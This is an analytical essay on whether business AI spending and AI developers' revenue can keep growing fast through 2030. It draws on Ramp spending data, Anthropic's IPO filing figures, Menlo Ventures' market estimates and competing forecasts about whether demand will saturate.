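Ramp's revisions increased the August drop in heavy spenders' spending per employee from 9.7% to 13%. Spending recovered most of that drop in September, and in October it was about 3% above July's level. That margin means little because Ramp has raised its July estimate by a third since August. The safest conclusion is that spending per employee in this group has been roughly flat since July.

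Total AI spending on Ramp reached a new peak in October, which counts against the idea that businesses have hit a limit. But it grew only 1.65% from September, so Kharazian was right about the slowdown. At that monthly rate, spending would rise by about 22% in a year, whereas tripling in a year would take growth of 9.6% a month.

### Cheaper tokens, more tokens

When the price per token falls by 41%, as it did between March and September, customers have to buy about 1.7 times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.59) to keep spending level. More recent data allow a direct comparison of price and volume. Between the week ending September 25 and the week ending October 23, the number of tokens in Ramp's sample rose by 37.1% and spending on them by 8.9%. The average price therefore changed by a factor of

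*1.089 ÷ 1.371 = 0.794*

which is a fall of about 21%, the figure Kharazian also gives. Volume needed to rise by only 26% to make up for it, so spending grew.

These numbers are not enough to derive a price elasticity, meaning the percentage by which use changes when the price changes by one percent, because the average price also depends on which models customers choose. Use rose by more than the average price fell, but that does not establish that price cuts raise revenue. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens at $1 per million, then adds a customer service chatbot that uses 37.1 million tokens at $0.24 per million. Its volume rises by 37.1%, its spending by 8.9%, and its average price falls by 21%, although no supplier has changed a price.

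There were also real price cuts. By September, for example, OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. But better models and new uses can raise volume even at constant prices, and the sample of firms may have changed. Isolating the effect of price would require a price cut that reached some customers but not other, similar ones.

The four-week comparison is also a poor guide to the trend because it starts from a price spike. OpenAI's average price was 48 cents per million tokens in early September, 80 cents in the week ending September 25 and 46 cents in the week ending October 23. If spending grew by 8.9% every four weeks, it would triple in a year, whereas Ramp's broader monthly figure implies growth of 22% a year.

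The downward pressure on prices is clearer. Anthropic's average price had held near 90 cents since June, which Kharazian took as a sign that it had some pricing power, but it fell to 61 cents by late October. Another competitor, Grok's developer SpaceXAI, is also gaining customers. The share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%.

### Beyond the engineering department

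For usage to keep growing faster than prices fall, AI probably has to spread well beyond programmers. In October engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and they were spending less than at their summer high despite using more AI. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. This is the best evidence so far of a second large use, but support chatbots can often run on fast, cheap models, so they may bring model developers less revenue per token. Image and video generation costs more. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, expects it to push spending up, though businesses so far use it mainly for marketing.

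AI agents that work without supervision could add far more demand because they can run outside working hours. SaaStr attributes most of the leading developers' revenue to a few hundred companies with agents running around the clock. But *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, by Stevens and Kharazian (2026), found that Sunday's share of the tokens businesses used fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments. If businesses used AI evenly all week, Sunday's share would be about 14%.

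The test is imperfect, because an agent that works through Tuesday night counts as weekday use, and a support chatbot is busiest when customers are awake. Still, it suggests that employees start most of the work. If so, a firm's token use can grow only as fast as its employees find more or longer tasks to give to AI.

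## Whether the revenue will last: company accounts and estimates to 2030

Ramp's records cover only its own customers, while an AI developer's accounts cover everyone who pays it, including the largest corporations, foreign firms and private subscribers. Anthropic published such accounts in the fall of 2026 because a company must file a registration statement, usually an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each.

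Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. To triple in a year, revenue must grow 31.6% a quarter, or 9.6% a month. At 47% a quarter, it would grow 4.6-fold in a year, so on these figures Anthropic was still growing well above the rate needed to triple.

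### A strong quarter with two slow months

The slowdown doesn't show in the quarterly figure because that figure compares one three-month total with another. Revenue rose so quickly in the spring that by July it was far above the second-quarter average of $3.9 billion a month. At the end of July, Anthropic reported a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. If revenue had stayed at that level through September, the third-quarter total would have been $16.25 billion, 41% more than the second. Growth in August and September added only six percentage points to the quarterly increase.

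If *g* is the factor by which revenue grew in each of those two months, then

*5.417 × (1 + g + g²) = 16.956*

and *g* is 1.043, or growth of 4.3% a month. SaaStr puts it at roughly 3 to 4%.

This inference depends heavily on how run rate is defined. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription fees. The July figure therefore covers roughly the whole month, as the equation requires. But it comes from internal data that nobody outside the company has verified, and it can include fees from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its rules. If July's revenue in the accounts was 5% lower than the run rate implies, revenue grew 9.5% a month in August and September, almost exactly the tripling pace, but if it was 5% higher, revenue fell slightly over those two months.

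Comparing run rates with each other avoids the problem. The table's September and October figures come from Ehsan, and its December and May figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 39% |
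| July 31 | $65 billion | 18% |
| September 30 | about $71 billion | 4.5% |
| October 31 | about $81 billion | 14% |

Growth slowed in August and September, but the slowdown had ended by October. Over the three months from July to October, revenue grew by an average of 7.6% a month, which would multiply it by 2.4 in a year. That average is a better guide than the two slow months or October alone, because some work may have moved from August to October. However, three months is a short record for a company whose growth has varied this much.

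### Prices, rivals and the summer

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after growing by $6.8 billion in the second. SaaStr attributes the $1.4 billion difference more to price cuts than to vacations. Use falls by about 20% for two weeks around Christmas, and an August lull would have had to be two and a half times as large as that to explain the whole difference. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimates that it lost about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters to "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts". That accounts for about two fifths of the difference, before counting any extra use that the lower prices encouraged.

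Competition may explain some of the rest. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. In September the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points for Anthropic. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the October data support that so far.

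OpenAI's revenue is harder to estimate. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. Subtracting Anthropic's revenue leaves about $35 billion for OpenAI, including subscriptions from individual ChatGPT users. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic reports some sales gross, which means it counts a customer's full payment, while companies that report net exclude a partner's share.

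Anthropic's revenue growth in October also seems at odds with Ramp's data, in which total AI spending grew by only 1.65% that month. Both figures can be right if Anthropic's growth came from customers who don't use Ramp, such as very large or foreign companies. Ramp may also raise its October estimate, as it has done for earlier months.

### Large customers and short commitments

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, up from about 950 a year earlier. According to Sacra, they supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Anthropic still depends on a few buyers, but less than it did in the first half of 2026. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue over the first nine months and 21% in the third quarter, so their first-half share must have been close to 29%.

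*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what they paid a year earlier, counting those who left as zero, so the group was paying nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the year to the third quarter. If retention covers the same period, customers from a year ago supplied almost three quarters of the latest quarter's revenue, and most of the growth came from existing customers spending more. But a ninefold average can hide many departures, and it includes the spring boom.

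These customers can easily leave or spend less. About 79% of revenue in the first nine months came from metered use, which a customer can cut overnight. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts customers' freedom to leave at any time with Anthropic's own long commitments. Signed contracts covered $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, about two months' worth at October's rate. Anthropic may also drop some customers. Those who broke its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

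Anthropic's obligations are far larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. Under some of these contracts, Anthropic must pay for capacity it does not use.

The filing contains no revenue forecast, but these commitments indicate roughly how much revenue Anthropic is counting on. They average $106 billion a year to the end of 2030. Third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure. To keep that ratio, revenue would have to average about $183 billion a year, a little over twice October's run rate. Anthropic will probably sign further contracts, which would raise that figure. Still, it could meet its present commitments with growth far below threefold a year. Anthropic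 warns investors in the filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### Menlo's $177 billion

Estimates of the whole market are much less certain than one company's accounts. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts enterprise spending on deploying generative AI at $176.8 billion, up from $33 billion in 2025. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) presents this as the total for 2026, but *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes it as an annualized rate for September.

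Menlo's total must be an annualized rate rather than revenue for all of 2026. Menlo assigns $122.7 billion of it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $54 billion if the last quarter runs at October's pace, and OpenAI and Google could hardly sell businesses the remaining $69 billion of AI that year.

In December 2025 Menlo described its figure for that year as what companies had spent. Comparing a full year's spending with a September run rate exaggerates growth. Anthropic's September run rate was about a third higher than its likely revenue for the year. If the same were true of the whole market, spending in 2026 would be about $133 billion, which is four times the 2025 figure instead of 5.4 times.

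Menlo has also revised its earlier figures. The 2025 edition of Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* put spending at $11.5 billion in 2024 and $37 billion in 2025. The new edition puts it at $8.5 billion and $33 billion, which raises the growth between those years from 3.2-fold to 3.9-fold. The revision probably reflects a change in scope. Menlo Ventures (2025) included money spent on training models, whereas the new edition counts only deployment and lists model development separately, at $102.5 billion.

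The total includes much more than model sales. Applications account for $77.3 billion, including $34 billion from coding tools and $25 billion from chatbots and assistants. The total may count some of that money twice. If a law firm pays $100 for a contract tool and the tool's maker pays $40 of that to Anthropic, adding application sales to model sales gives $140, although the law firm spent only $100.

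For the 2025 edition, Menlo combined a survey of buyers with its own bottom-up model of the market. For the new edition, it surveyed about 400 American decision-makers in September 2026. Together they control a little over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of the total, so the headline figure must come mostly from Menlo's model. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic. That is a good reason to be careful with its finding that Anthropic's share of business spending on model access rose from 40% to 55%.

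In the survey, 55% of the spending that enterprises added in 2026 came from new budgets, 22% from software budgets, and about 23% from labor and other budgets. The average enterprise spent 2.5 times what it had planned, but the median spent only 1.2 times, so a small group of heavy users accounted for most of the overrun.

### Why the totals differ fortyfold

*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, an independent comparison from 2026, gives four figures for 2025: Menlo's original $37 billion, $100 to $135 billion from adding up AI vendors' run rates, and $307 billion and $1.478 trillion from the research firms IDC and Gartner, respectively. It treats each as correct within its scope. Menlo's figure covers businesses' spending on generative AI, which the comparison takes to be American only, though Menlo's newer figure is described as global. The vendor total is worldwide and projects their latest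 revenue over a full year. IDC measures a broader category of AI solutions, and Gartner counts all AI spending, including servers and other hardware.

Gartner puts total AI spending for 2026 at $2.59 trillion, according to *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* (Blake, 2026). That figure is not good evidence that demand will last, because much of it is technology companies' spending on data centers in the hope of future customers.

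### What tripling until 2030 would take

The table starts from Todd's combined $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026.

| July | Tripling every year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $300 billion | $200 billion |
| 2028 | $900 billion | $400 billion |
| 2029 | $2.7 trillion | $800 billion |
| 2030 | $8.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

On the tripling path, two companies would by 2028 take in more than the entire market for subscription business software, which SaaStr puts at a little over $600 billion. By 2029 their revenue would pass Gartner's figure for all AI spending in 2026, including hardware. The world now spends somewhat more than $6 trillion a year on information technology and produces about $120 trillion of goods and services, of which a little over half goes to workers. Revenue of $8.1 trillion would exceed all of today's IT spending and equal about 7% of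 world output, or 13% of wages.

That is possible only if, within four years, AI does a large part of the work that people are now paid for or adds a great deal to output. Doubling each year would require much less. Revenue of $1.6 trillion is about 1.3% of world output and under 3% of wages, though it would still equal a quarter of today's IT spending. Demand would also be far from saturated, since the two companies would add $800 billion in the final year alone, eight times their run rate in July 2026. If their combined revenue grew 2.4-fold a year, the pace Anthropic kept up from July to October, it would reach about $3.4 trillion, between these two paths.

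Most published forecasts have been lower. The consultancy Bain estimated in September 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power that demand would require, and expected them to fall $800 billion short. That implies $1.2 trillion for the whole industry, which is below the combined revenue of two companies if each doubled its revenue every year.

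The record so far favors higher forecasts. In November 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic projected up to $70 billion of revenue for 2028, and its run rate passed that level in the fall of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Company leaders, by contrast, had been slightly too optimistic about AI overall. These results come from a boom, when almost any cautious forecast looks too low, and they cannot show when the boom will end.

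### The case for saturation

People who expect demand to level off point first to how much companies are spending on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of the startup Mill: "The risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models is existential and, frankly, escalating." An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Blake reports that Microsoft cut its internal spending on Claude by more than a third, from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year, and moved employees to its own GitHub Copilot. Another concern is that, in Ramp's data, the AI developers depend on a few hundred venture-backed firms.

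Cheaper models seriously threaten developers' revenue, even if they don't threaten AI use. According to 岳, open models, which anyone can download and run, rose from 11% to 19% of American enterprises' tokens in the year to September 2026. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models. If open models reached half of all tokens, with volume and prices unchanged, spending on closed models would fall by 38%. So far the damage is small, because open models' share of spending fell from 6% to 4% as their prices dropped.

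Others point to how slowly companies change. The analyst Vellante (2026), in *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*, argues that AI will pay for itself only once firms reorganize their work, staffing and products around it. If data centers catch up with demand before then, he expects a dangerous glut, with the highest risk in 2029. He also notes that personal computers and the internet took years to show productivity gains. In a McKinsey survey that Blake cites, 37% of organizations reported some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as a year earlier.

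Vellante's argument is about timing. A glut in 2029 could ruin investors and lower prices even while businesses used more AI every year, much as they kept using the internet after the dot-com crash.

### The case against it

Those who expect growth to continue answer that software budgets are the wrong measure of how much companies can spend on AI. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, says his company runs with three people and more than 20 AI agents, which it pays for with the salaries of employees who left and were not replaced. He invests in companies that sell such agents, so his firm is hardly typical, but it shows how a company can pay for AI out of its payroll.

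Better models have also created new uses. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models that Menlo has also backed, agents' token use has grown 37-fold since it overtook human use in February 2026, and agents now account for 80% of tokens. However, OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to try new models, and Ramp's weekend figures show little sign of unattended agents at ordinary businesses. Blake reports that Gartner nevertheless expects the cost of running a model in each automated workflow to rise more than fivefold through 2028, because the tasks will become more complex. That spending would be revenue for model developers, provided customers find the work worth it.

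Madrona, a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 senior decision-makers for its *Enterprise AI Report* (2026) and found that 74% planned to expand their AI budgets over the next twelve months and almost none planned to cut them. These plans are encouraging for 2027 but provide little evidence about 2030.

Spending per user has a lot of room to grow, because employers spend far more on heavy users than on light ones. In figures that SaaStr takes from Anthropic's filing, business users of Claude who did not use its coding tool cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did cost roughly 20 times as much, or about $18,000 a year. That is more than three times the $5,200 per employee that the typical large firm would have to spend for revenue to keep tripling every year until 2030. Some employers evidently find AI worth that much for their programmers already.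 For revenue to keep tripling, AI would have to become about a third as valuable for the average employee as it is for those programmers, and that average includes the accountants, nurses and shop assistants who now use it for a few minutes a day or not at all.
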